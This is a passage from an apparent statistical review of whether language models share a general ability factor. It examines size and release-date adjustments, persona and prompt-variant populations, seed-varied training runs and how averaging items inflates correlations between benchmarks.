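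This is good evidence against the single-channel version, at least for knowledge and code. It also counts against the strict version of the discrete-skills hypothesis, in which all networks learn the same skills in the same order. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses that version to derive a formula in which parameters and text both limit how many skills a network learns, and loss depends only on that number. The best split between parameters and text would then be the same for every skill. But two channels are still far fewer than thousands, and a model with one general reasoning process and a separate store of facts could also produce the results that Roberts and colleagues report.

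Experiments that vary the training budget can't fully determine whether the factor reflects a unified mechanism, because a list of unconnected skills behaves like a single ability as long as networks learn the skills in a fixed order. Comparing a damaged network with naturally weaker ones could distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the odd-numbered skills on the list are mathematical and the even-numbered ones are legal. If a researcher deleted the odd-numbered skills from a network that had learned the first 200, it would lose all its mathematics and none of its law, unlike any network that had simply learned fewer skills.

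## Whether the factor survives when scale is held fixed

If scale is the only reason that benchmark scores correlate, they should stop correlating among models of equal scale. Researchers can test this with models of all scales by subtracting the part of each score that scale predicts and checking whether what remains still correlates. They can also train many models with equal resources and compare them, but this costs far more, so most of the evidence comes from statistical adjustment.

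### Partial correlation

A partial correlation measures how closely scores on two tests are related when a third variable, such as model size, is held fixed. To hold size fixed, an analyst predicts each test's scores from the logarithm of the parameter count, subtracts the predictions from the actual scores, and correlates the differences. If the result is positive, models that do better than expected for their size on one test tend to do so on the other.

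If *r*(*j*,*k*) is the correlation between two tests, and ρ(*j*) and ρ(*k*) are their correlations with log size, the partial correlation is

(*r*(*j*,*k*) − ρ(*j*) × ρ(*k*)) / √((1 − ρ(*j*)²) × (1 − ρ(*k*)²))

The numerator subtracts the correlation that size alone would produce. The denominator rescales the result, because scores vary less once the effect of size is removed.

The tests in Ilić and Gignac's data correlate at 0.73 on average. If each test correlates at 0.5 with log parameters, the partial correlation between tests is (0.73 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.64, so holding size fixed makes little difference. The partial correlation would fall to zero only if each test correlated with log parameters at √0.73, or about 0.85.

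The figure of 0.5 is an estimate, because the published correlations are between size and the general factor, not each test. Across 577 models, parameter count had a correlation of 0.54 with general factor scores and a rank correlation of 0.62. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so taking the logarithm of parameter count doesn't change it. The average test has a loading of 0.81 on the factor, so if size affects the tests only through the factor, a typical test should correlate with size at about 0.81 × 0.62 = 0.50.

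Kearns adjusted actual test scores for model size, using an S-shaped curve to predict each of the 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks from size. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negative. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62 to 49 percent of the variance. The remaining correlation is hard to reconcile with Kearns's conclusion that the general factor is a proxy for scale, at least if scale means the number of parameters.

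### Why parameter count is a poor measure of scale

A factor that survives this adjustment could still come entirely from scale. Suppose compute is the only common cause, and each of two tests correlates 0.9 with log compute, so that they correlate 0.81 with each other. Suppose also that log parameters correlate only 0.6 with log compute, because developers train models of the same size on very different amounts of text. Each test then correlates 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 with log parameters, and the partial correlation is

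(0.81 − 0.29) / (1 − 0.29) = 0.73

An analyst who held only parameter count fixed would find a strong general factor and might conclude that scale could not explain it, even though scale fully explains it in this example.

Ilić and Gignac point out that adding parameters without proportionally more training text should bring smaller gains. They also say that architecture, data quality and fine-tuning affect performance, but they could not find this information for enough models to include it.

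Models of equal scale can still differ in training quality, which could keep their scores correlated even if compute were measured perfectly. The remaining correlations are therefore evidence that parameter count is not the whole explanation, but only weak evidence for a shared mechanism.

### Adjusting for release date

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer adjusted for release date instead of size. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, but he had parameter counts for only 13 of them. More than half of the table was empty, so the 90 percent share he reports for the first component comes from only the 19 models with scores on all five of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond.

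Part of that share comes from newer models being better at everything. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance from the line. Release date accounted for 47 percent of the variance on GSM8K and 72 percent on GPQA Diamond, with the other three benchmarks in between. After he removed this trend, all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive and averaged 0.71, and the first component explained 77 percent of the remaining variance.

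Krakauer compares the 0.71 with an average of 0.82 before the adjustment, but the 0.82 comes from a different set of eight benchmarks. If the first component explains 90 percent of the variance in five tests with nearly equal weights, their average correlation is about 0.88. Release date therefore mattered more than his comparison suggests.

The analysis is good evidence that the general factor is more than a trend over time. It is weaker evidence that the factor is more than an effect of scale, because developers release models of different sizes at the same time. For instance, Krakauer's table includes all three sizes of Claude 3, which Anthropic launched together. For the same reason, the positive correlations he finds among models released within a few months of one another are weaker evidence against a purely statistical factor than he suggests.

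### The rise and fall of the factor

Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks, leaving out GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

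He argues that the general factor was strongest while all developers took the same approach of training bigger models on more text, and that it weakened as they began to specialize, for example in code or in models that reason at length before answering.

These samples are too small to support that history. With seven models, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.96, which includes the previous period's 0.90. Averaging six correlations doesn't help much, since they all come from the same seven models. The first period had only three models, which can differ along at most two dimensions, so the first component had to explain at least half of the variance whatever the scores were.

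The second eigenvalue of 1.24 that Krakauer reports for the first period is too high. The eigenvalues of four benchmarks must add up to 4, and a first component of 79 percent leaves only 0.84 for all the others, which is below the value of 1 that would suggest a second factor. He probably divided by the number of models when standardizing the scores and by one fewer when computing the correlations, which would inflate the eigenvalues in a sample this small. Correcting for this lowers the second eigenvalue in the last period from 1.88 to 1.41. That is still above 1, but Krakauer says that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

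Even a real decline could come from scores nearing the maximum rather than from models becoming more specialized. On the five-benchmark version, average scores rose from 59 percent in the second period to 80 percent in the third. Models close to the maximum score on a test can't differ much on it, which weakens its correlations with other tests.

### Why the leftover correlations are negative

Krakauer then removed the first component itself from the five benchmarks and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that once the general factor is removed, getting better at one kind of task means getting worse at another.

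The average is negative mostly because of arithmetic. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights on the first component (0.44 to 0.46), so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average. Suppose a model's standardized scores are 1.4, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. Subtracting their average, 1.0, leaves 0.4, 0.2, 0, −0.2 and −0.4. These differences add up to zero, as they would for any model, so a model that is above its own average on some benchmarks has to be below it on others.

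Because the sum is always zero, its variance is zero too. The variance of a sum equals the variances of its parts plus the covariances between them, counting each pair twice. If the five leftovers each have variance *v*, and *c* is their average covariance, then

5*v* + 20*c* = 0, so *c* = −*v*/4

The average correlation among *p* tests is therefore −1/(*p* − 1), or −0.25 for five tests, which is almost exactly what Krakauer found. Any five tests with equal weights would give this result, whether or not models face trade-offs.

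The individual pairs are more informative than the average. The leftovers for MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at +0.59 and those for GSM8K and HumanEval at +0.53, while those for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at −0.80. The same grouping appears in the scores adjusted only for release date, where the arithmetic above doesn't apply: GSM8K and HumanEval correlated at 0.90, MATH and GPQA Diamond at 0.86, and GSM8K and GPQA Diamond at 0.47. This suggests a real difference between hard reasoning and routine execution. But even the weakest of the date-adjusted correlations is clearly positive, so models that scored better than expected for their release date on one kind of task usually did so on the other.

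Krakauer's parallel analysis found no second factor, but it could not have found one. A second factor would have needed an eigenvalue above 1.48, and the first eigenvalue was 4.50 out of a total of 5, which left 0.50 for the other four combined.

Krakauer concluded that the split between reasoning and execution is mechanistic but the finer structure is not. For example, the leftover correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third.

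With four benchmarks, the leftovers must correlate at about −0.33 on average, so most pairs will be negative in any period. This weakens the case for the mechanistic half, because all four pairs that kept their sign were negative. The correlation between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond is better evidence, since it was far below that average in both periods (−0.74 and −0.77), but each figure comes from only seven models.

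### Estimating size and capabilities together

The main proposal in Kearns's thesis is a "structured capabilities" statistical model, which estimates the effect of size and the underlying capabilities in one step. Model *i*'s position on capability *k* depends partly on its number of parameters, *n*(*i*):

*f*(*i*,*k*) = *w*(*k*) × log *n*(*i*) + *u*(*i*,*k*)

Its score on task *j* then depends on its capabilities:

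*s*(*i*,*j*) = Σ λ(*j*,*k*) × *f*(*i*,*k*) + *e*(*i*,*j*)

Here *w*(*k*) is the effect of size on the capability, *u*(*i*,*k*) is the part of it that size doesn't explain, and *e*(*i*,*j*) is error specific to one task. Ordinary factor analysis has no term for size, while Ruan and colleagues' scaling laws have no term for task-specific error. Kearns first transforms the scores to correct for lucky guesses and straighten their S-shaped rise with size.

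Including size made the fit to the correlations slightly worse, lowering the comparative fit index from 0.984 to 0.978. But it improved the Akaike information criterion from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better), with only five more quantities to estimate. This criterion falls as a statistical model makes the data more probable and rises with each extra quantity the model has to estimate.

This improvement shows that size helps to predict scores, but something general could still remain after accounting for size. The part of each capability that size doesn't explain can still affect many tasks, and the statistical model allows the five capabilities to correlate with one another.

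Kearns also tested how well the approach predicts new scores. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated the capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80 percent of scores on the remaining task to learn how its scores depend on those capabilities, and predicted the top 20 percent.

| Basis for the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
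| Principal components, following Ruan and colleagues | 1.473 |
| Parameter count alone | 3.561 |

Structured capabilities beat principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637). About 70 percent of that difference came from a single task, on which both methods did badly.

The much larger error for parameter count matters more here, because it shows that a model's scores on other tasks provide a lot of information about its score on a new task beyond what its size provides.

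### Separating size from developers' choices

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, separated size from several other influences on scores. They used more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard as Kearns but, unlike Kearns, included all six of its benchmarks. They linked about 40 percent of the variation in scores to model size. In a separate calculation, about 9 percent was associated with the contributor who submitted the model, 4 percent with its architecture and 2 percent with its type of tuning. The contributor's share probably reflects differences in training data, compute and methods that the leaderboard doesn't record.

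They then analyzed answers to individual questions. In their preferred statistical model, each answer depends on a general factor and on a second factor specific to its benchmark. They estimated how much each factor rises with size, accounting for the contributor and the type of tuning.

| Factor | Change per tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|
| General | 1.05 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 0.52 |
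| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 0.13 |
| GPQA (science) | 0.07 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 0.04 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (puzzles) | −0.05 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −0.08 |

The estimate for the general factor was also the most stable when the researchers repeated the analysis with different samples of questions. Its reliability was 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at most 0.57 for the effect of size on any other factor.

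Size therefore raises scores mostly through the general factor, with some extra benefit for knowledge. This is partly true by definition, because in the statistical model anything that raises all the scores together counts as part of the general factor. Separate mechanisms for mathematics, science and puzzles would produce the same table if they all improved with size.

Models tuned to follow instructions in a chat format scored 1.82 units higher on the IFEval factor than untuned models, but 1.03 lower on the MuSR factor and 0.22 lower on the general factor. The researchers suggest that training models to follow instructions may impair more flexible reasoning. The two groups could also have differed before tuning, because developers choose which models to tune.

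In the same analysis, the BIG-Bench Hard factor was almost unrelated to size or to any kind of tuning, and Hardy and colleagues conclude that progress on that benchmark comes from the general factor. BIG-Bench Hard may therefore be a poor place to look for separate capabilities, which is a reason to be careful with Kearns's results, since all of Kearns's tasks come from it.

### Models trained with equal compute

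The cleanest way to hold scale fixed is to train many models with the same number of parameters on the same amount of text. One option is to change only the random seed, which can determine the weights' starting values and the order of the training text. *Pythia* (2023) puts the cost of 25 seeds at about 10 million dollars, and the Pythia developers decided against this approach.

Some smaller sets of models would suit a test of the general factor, although they were built to measure how much results vary from run to run. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) uses ten models with 7 billion parameters each, trained on 210 billion tokens, which differ only in their starting weights. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) added 45 training runs to five existing ones, for a total of ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters.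 For each test, an analyst could subtract the average score at each size from the scores of the PolyPythias runs at that size, then correlate the remainders across tests. The tests would have to be easy, because models this small can do little more than guess on a test like GPQA Diamond.

The main difficulty is that seeds change scores very little. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three versions of a 3-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seeds averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across a set of benchmarks. Chance can easily produce larger differences on a single benchmark. Suppose that on 100 of 1,000 questions, one of two equally good models is right and the other is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the one that is right. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of 10 questions, or one percentage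 point.

Noise this large would make a real correlation look much weaker. If half of the variance on each of two tests is noise, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.4. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.4 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.31 to 0.82.

A strong correlation across seeds could also be misleading. Van der Wal and colleagues found that training was generally consistent, with a few outlier runs. In a sample of ten, one failed run that does badly on every test can make all the tests correlate, even if the other nine show no pattern. Conversely, if every run developed the same general ability to the same degree, the tests would not correlate at all.

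Changing the training data produces larger differences, but the correlations then depend on what researchers change. Roberts and colleagues found that knowledge and code have different best splits of compute between parameters and training text, so moving from one skill's best split toward the other's helps one skill and hurts the other. The two scores would then correlate negatively among models between those splits. If researchers instead varied the quality of all the training text, both scores would probably rise and fall together.

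## Correlations within a population made from one model

Training many models that differ only in their random seeds is expensive, and their scores barely differ. A cheaper option is to use one trained model and vary how it takes the tests. Each variation counts as a separate test-taker, so a researcher can get 100 rows of scores from a single model and compute correlations and factors in the usual way.

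Researchers mostly create these test-takers by repeated sampling, prompt variants or personas. In repeated sampling, they give the model the same input many times and rely on random sampling to vary the answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. At zero, the model always produces its most probable token, and higher temperatures make less probable tokens more likely to be chosen.

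Prompt variants change the text around the questions, for example by rewording the instructions, reordering the answer options or adding worked examples. The model's weights stay the same, but every answer's probability can shift.

A persona is a description of someone and an instruction to answer as that person would. The description can be as short as "a first-year law student" or as long as a real person's answers to a questionnaire. Personas change the task, because the answer that best fits the instruction is the one that person would give, even if it is wrong.

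### Why reruns alone cannot reveal structure

Suppose a model answers item *j* correctly with probability *p*(*j*) and item *k* with probability *p*(*k*). If each item has its own conversation and the prompt and settings never change, nothing about the draw for one item can affect the draw for the other. The probability of getting both right is therefore *p*(*j*) × *p*(*k*). The covariance of two items scored right or wrong is the probability of getting both right minus the product of the separate probabilities:

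covariance(*j*,*k*) = *p*(*j*) × *p*(*k*) − *p*(*j*) × *p*(*k*) = 0

A benchmark score is a sum of item scores, so the covariance between two benchmarks is the sum of the covariances between their items. These are all zero, however the model's abilities are organized. With 100 reruns, chance will produce correlations of about 0.1, positive or negative, but these shrink toward zero as the number of reruns increases.

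Correlations therefore require a shared disturbance *d*, such as a prompt or a persona, that varies from one test-taker to the next. The probabilities become *p*(*j*,*d*) and *p*(*k*,*d*). For any given *d* the draws are still independent, so the only covariance left is the one between the probabilities themselves:

covariance(*j*,*k*) = covariance of *p*(*j*,*d*) and *p*(*k*,*d*) across all the disturbances used

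The result depends on how the model reacts to each disturbance and also on which disturbances the researcher picked.

Giving the whole test in one conversation also breaks the independence, because the model can read its earlier answers while producing later ones. An early choice, such as answering without any working, can carry over to every later item. The resulting correlations partly reflect the order of the questions.

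### Factors that come from the disturbance

Varying the temperature can create a factor that has little to do with the subject of the questions. Suppose a model answers two questions, each with two options, and at a temperature of 1 it gets the easier one right 70 percent of the time and the harder one 40 percent of the time. Halving the temperature squares each option's probability and then rescales the two to add up to 1. The correct answers now have probabilities of 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84 percent, and 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or 31 percent. Runs at lower temperatures therefore do better on easy questions and worse on hard ones. Across runs at mixed temperatures, easy questions will correlate positively with one another and negatively with hard ones, whether they are about law or arithmetic.

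Prompt variants can produce a common factor that reflects answer formatting. Suppose that 10 of 100 prompts make the model write its answers in a form that the scoring software often can't read, which lowers every benchmark score by 30 points. The prompts also shift each benchmark score independently, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The formatting failures contribute a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 30² = 81 squared points to every benchmark, and the independent shifts contribute 4. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 81/85, or about 0.95, across the 100 prompts.

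Giving one model different personas is the easiest way to produce whatever correlation structure one likes. The invented scores below are for a model that follows its instructions closely and has separate skills for the two subjects.

| Persona | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Expert in everything | 90 | 80 |
| Novice in everything | 50 | 40 |
| Mathematician who never studied law | 90 | 40 |
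| Lawyer who is bad at mathematics | 50 | 80 |

The scores correlate at +1 across the first two personas, −1 across the last two and 0 across all four. A researcher who used only expert and novice personas of various grades would find a strong general factor. That factor would measure how far the model complies with prompts that call for poor performance, and the model could still have all its original skills.

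What the model has learned about people could also produce such a factor, even if no prompt specifies an overall level of ability. Human test scores correlate positively, and a model trained on human writing has probably learned that good students tend to be good at most subjects. If the persona is "a student who got top marks in physics", the model may give better history answers too. The researcher would then recover a general factor from one model, but it would reflect the correlations in human test scores.

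Models are not very good at playing weak students. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), models trained as helpful assistants lean towards correct answers, and prompts shift their responses only within a narrow band. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compares people and language models on a digital-skills scale. On the items about personal computers, people chose the lowest of four categories in 21.5 percent of responses, and language models did so in 0.18 percent. About 14 percent of the people chose the lowest category on every item, but none of the simulated respondents did.

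Questionnaires also have the problem of response styles. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* reports that models often agree both that they are introverted and that they are extraverted. If a model agrees more readily under some prompts than others, its agreement with all the items will rise and fall together, even for items that contradict each other. A similar bias appears in differences between models. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), the first principal component of models' questionnaire answers had an absolute correlation of 0.91 with a score based on a questionnaire about socially desirable responding.

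### How noise hides a real correlation

Even with a well-chosen set of prompts, the correlations can be almost invisible. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items and the model has a 70 percent chance of getting each one right. The number of correct answers then has a sampling variance of 100 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 21 squared points, or a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. Suppose also that switching prompts really does change the model's expected score, with a standard deviation of 2 points and so a variance of 4. The reliability, meaning the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences, is

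4 / (4 + 21) = 0.16

If changing the prompt shifts the true scores on two such benchmarks in exact proportion, their true correlation is 1. The observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, or 0.16 here. With 100 prompts, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.35. Someone who saw this result could easily conclude that the two abilities are unrelated in this model.

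Using more items reduces the problem. With 2,000 items, the sampling variance of the percentage score falls to 1.05 squared points, so the reliability rises to 4/5.05, or 0.79. The same perfect correlation is then measured as 0.79, with an interval from about 0.70 to 0.85 for 100 prompts.

Asking the same 100 items 20 times under each prompt also gives 2,000 answers and reduces the sampling variance by the same amount. But a new wording can also change the model's answer from right to wrong on one item and from wrong to right on another, for reasons particular to those items. Adding new items averages out this noise, which repeating the same items does not reduce.

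The figure of 21 is also close to a worst case for a benchmark with a 70 percent average. If a model always gets the same 70 items right and the same 30 wrong, rerunning it produces no sampling variance. Real models fall between these two cases, and larger ones are probably closer to the second, since *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* found that they are overconfident on multiple-choice questions.

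A researcher can estimate reliability by splitting each benchmark in half and correlating the scores on the two halves across prompts. If the two halves of a mathematics benchmark don't correlate, its scores are too unreliable to test whether mathematics correlates with law.

### One model as 401 respondents

The clearest attempt to treat repeated runs as a population is a personality study, *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024). It gave two questionnaires to 365 people and collected 401 runs from each of three OpenAI models that are now old: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The HEXACO-60 has 60 items on six broad traits such as extraversion, and the other questionnaire has 42 items on "dark" traits such as sadistic cruelty. Each run had the questionnaires in its prompt and a temperature drawn at random between 0 and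 1.

The models' answers were mostly unusable for factor analysis. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer on every run to some items in both questionnaires, and an item that never varies can't correlate with anything. The dark-trait answers from the other two models had too little in common to justify looking for factors. On the HEXACO-60, the expected six-factor statistical model produced impossible correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and reached no solution for GPT-4. It also fit the human answers poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.75.

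Peereboom and colleagues conclude that questionnaires made for humans do not validly measure similar traits in language models, and that the traits may not exist in them. The second conclusion is much harder to support with this design, because a model with a completely stable personality would also show no personality factors across its runs. The same would probably be true of a person who filled in the questionnaire 401 times in one afternoon with no memory of the earlier attempts.

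The researchers point out that nobody knows whether a language model is more like a population or an individual. Because no one can validate a questionnaire on one individual, they had to assume that a model is more like a population. Their exploratory analysis found five factors in GPT-3.5 Turbo's HEXACO answers and seven in GPT-4's. But temperatures varied between runs and many items shared one prompt, so those factors could easily describe the testing procedure.

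How much a model's answers vary also depends on the model. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) reports the spread of five models' answers to survey questions about study habits. On one group of items, the standard deviation was about 1.7 points on every item for the Llama model and between 0.7 and 0.8 on most items for the GPT model. *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models' personality scores varied more than people's over repeated tests and changed when the items were reworded. A comparison of factor structures would have to allow for such differences, because correlations are harder to detect when the spread is narrow.

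### Pooling runs from several models

Some studies put repeated runs from several models into one table, which mixes differences between models with variation between runs of the same model. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Contreras gave every item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers, each time in a fresh conversation. A factor analysis of 240 of the items produced five factors, which Contreras calls responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity.

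The full data could make a table of 750 runs, 30 from each of 25 models, but these are not 750 independent test-takers. Each item had its own conversation, so a single model's runs should be uncorrelated across items, and the factors can only come from differences between the models' averages. Contreras accounted for this properly by weighting the runs so that each model counted once, and he repeated the analysis on the 25 models' averages alone. He found the same five factors, with a similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means identical patterns of loadings. So the five factors describe how the models differ, and the 30 runs only made the measurement of each model more precise.

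The closest data of this kind on ability come from education research. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues tested six chatbots (an older and a newer version each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude) on a 22-item chemistry test and the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam. Each chatbot took each test 20 times in separate sessions, and the researchers pooled the 120 runs of each test. They wanted to find questions that are unusually easy or hard for chatbots compared with students, and pooling is less of a problem for that purpose.

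Pooling different models would be a serious problem for a factor analysis of the same rows. The chatbots' scores had two peaks, one for the older versions and one for the newer. Suppose three older models have a 50 percent chance of getting each item right and three newer ones have a 90 percent chance, and split a 40-item test into halves of 20. The older models average 10 on each half and the newer ones 18, so the variance between models is 16. The average sampling variance within a model is 3.4. If answers are independent within each model, the two halves are uncorrelated within each of the six models, but their correlation over all 120 runs is 16/19.4, or 0.82.

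Zeinfeld and colleagues also attached each test as a single file and asked for a list of final answers. Any correlations within one chatbot's 20 runs could therefore come from answering all the questions at once. With only 20 runs, a correlation also has to reach about 0.44 to be distinguishable from zero.

### Personas built from real people

*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) is a much better-controlled persona study. It used 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires on empathy, mood, peace of mind, personality, self-image, life satisfaction and loneliness. The researchers put one student's answers to one questionnaire in the prompt and had the model predict that student's answers to the others. They used a separate call for each predicted item and recorded the most probable answer instead of sampling. Neither random draws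 nor earlier predictions could link the items, so all the correlations had to come from the personas.

The researchers tested 14 versions of the open models Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, with and without instruction tuning. For each version, they correlated the predicted scores with the students' real scores and compared these correlations with those in the students' own answers. Larger models came closer to the human pattern but also exaggerated it. A slope of 1 would mean that the model's correlations increase by the same amount as the human ones. The slope was 0.52 for the smallest tuned Qwen model and 1.53 for the largest. Correcting for measurement error in the human answers reduced the slopes for models with at least 7 billion parameters to between 1.19 and 1.39, still above 1.

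We should expect any good predictor to exaggerate correlations somewhat. Suppose loneliness and life satisfaction correlate at −0.5 among students. Someone who knows only a student's standardized loneliness score should predict a standardized satisfaction score of −0.5 times that number. These predictions correlate at −1 with loneliness because they leave out everything else that affects satisfaction. Traits can therefore correlate more strongly across a population of personas than across the people they imitate.

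*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found a similar excess when 37 models stood in for human survey respondents. Averaged over the models, the general factor's share of the common variance was 0.08 to 0.12 higher than in people on all four questionnaires. By a standard criterion, 67 percent of the pairs of subscales were too closely related to count as measuring different things, compared with 33 percent (4 of 12) in people. But the models answered all the items in a single call, so part of the excess could come from the models keeping later answers consistent with earlier ones.

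Both studies show that models have learned how people's answers correlate, but not that the models have the traits themselves. Similarly, a weather forecaster's predictions of wind and rain correlate because storms bring both, and that correlation reveals very little about how the forecaster thinks.

Hsu and colleagues recorded the models' internal activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text, for personas with high and low scores on each of 16 subscales. They used the difference between the average activations for high and low scores as the direction for each subscale, then checked whether subscales that correlate in people have similar directions in the network. The agreement was 0.66 for the largest tuned Qwen model, 0.42 for the tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen and 0.37 for the tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama. None of the seven untuned models exceeded 0.14.

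But the largest untuned Qwen model, with an agreement of only 0.13, still had a behavioral slope of 1.28. Either a model can reproduce the human correlations without organizing its directions in this way, or the method fails to detect that organization in untuned models. Across the 14 versions, those with closer agreement tended to exaggerate more (correlation 0.68, or 0.69 with model size held fixed), but this is again a correlation between models.

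Another of their methods trained a simple statistical predictor, called a probe, to recover the students' real answers from the activations. The correlations among the probe's predictions had slopes of 1.38 to 1.77, even in small models whose own answers had slopes near 0.5. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the activations contain information about the persona's answers, and the probe could have learned the human correlations from the real students' answers it was trained on. A test with artificial data also showed that this kind of probe inflates the slopes.

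Hsu and colleagues conclude in their conference abstract that models differ in their output mainly because of how they read out a structure that they all represent. In the full paper, they claim only that the information is present and partly organized like the human pattern, not that the models use the measured directions to produce their answers. Adding such directions to the activations changed the answers. The effect matched the human pattern significantly in one run on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but not in another run with a different kind of direction.

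### What a study of abilities would need

These personality results don't settle how abilities are organized inside a model. Questionnaire items have no correct answers, so a model can change its answers without gaining or losing any skill. The answers also may not describe the model's behavior. When Contreras compared the 25 models' self-descriptions with human ratings of what they wrote, the correlation averaged 0.09.

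A useful study of abilities would test one model on several large benchmarks, with each item in its own conversation, under at least 100 prompts that don't mention how well to perform. It would count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. A first test with five benchmarks of 2,000 items each and 100 prompts would take a million answers per model, about four times as many responses as Contreras collected from all 25 models together.

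No study described here meets all of these requirements. Zeinfeld and colleagues measured ability, but they used few items and runs and gave each test in a single session. Hsu and colleagues used enough test-takers and separate calls, but they measured traits rather than ability.

If such a study found strong correlations, the next step would be to change the source of variation. Rewording the instructions and changing the worked examples might each make mathematics and law scores rise or fall together, but in different ratios. That would count against a single cause, by VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test that doesn't use loadings. If the correlations were near zero even after correction for noise, the model could still have a general ability that prompts don't affect, just as the COGITO data could not rule out a stable capacity in people. Damaged copies of the model are more promising test-takers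 because damage can affect abilities that prompts don't, and it gives the model no instruction to comply with.

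## What item-by-item results add to benchmark averages

A benchmark score is an average over many questions, and averaging strengthens correlations. Two benchmarks can correlate strongly across models even if any question from one correlates only weakly with any question from the other.

Suppose two benchmarks have *n* items each, every item has a variance of 1, and every pair of items correlates at *r*, whether or not both come from the same benchmark. The variance of each total is then *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*. The covariance between the totals is *n*²*r*, because each item in one benchmark forms a pair with each item in the other. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

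correlation of the totals = *n* × *r* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If two benchmarks have 100 items each and every pair of items correlates at only 0.05, the benchmarks' total scores correlate at 5/5.95, or 0.84. With 10 items each, the totals would correlate at 0.34, and with 1,000 items, at 0.98. The correlation rises with length because variation specific to single items largely cancels out, while the small amount of variation they share adds up.

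The first principal component's share of the variance grows in the same way. Across ten such benchmarks, with 1,000 items in total, the first component explains about 5 percent of the variance in the items but 86 percent of the variance in the ten benchmark totals.

### What the averaging effect implies

Averaging can't create a correlation between benchmarks whose items are uncorrelated, however long the benchmarks are. If items correlate at 0.10 within a benchmark and 0.05 between benchmarks, two 100-item totals correlate at 5/(1 + 99 × 0.10), or 0.46. Adding items can never raise this above 0.05/0.10 = 0.5. A correlation of nearly 1 between long law and mathematics benchmarks therefore reflects a real pattern across the models, in which a law question correlates with a mathematics question almost as strongly as with another law question.

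Benchmark scores can correlate strongly across models even if no single mechanism in each model produces them. Suppose 1,000 skills vary independently across models, and each item draws equally on 50 of them picked at random. Two items then share 2.5 skills on average, so they correlate at about 2.5/50 = 0.05, and two 100-item benchmarks correlate at about 0.84. A single ability with a loading of 0.22 on every item would produce the same correlations. But removing that ability from a model would affect every item, while removing one of the 1,000 skills would affect only about 5 percent of them.

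Weak correlations between items aren't evidence against a single mechanism either, because one right or wrong answer is a very noisy measure of anything.

Analyzing individual items removes the arbitrary choice of how to group questions into benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that splitting a benchmark in two roughly doubles its weight in an analysis of averages, even though the questions are the same. The paper still uses averages because item-level results aren't available for many benchmarks.

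### Item response theory

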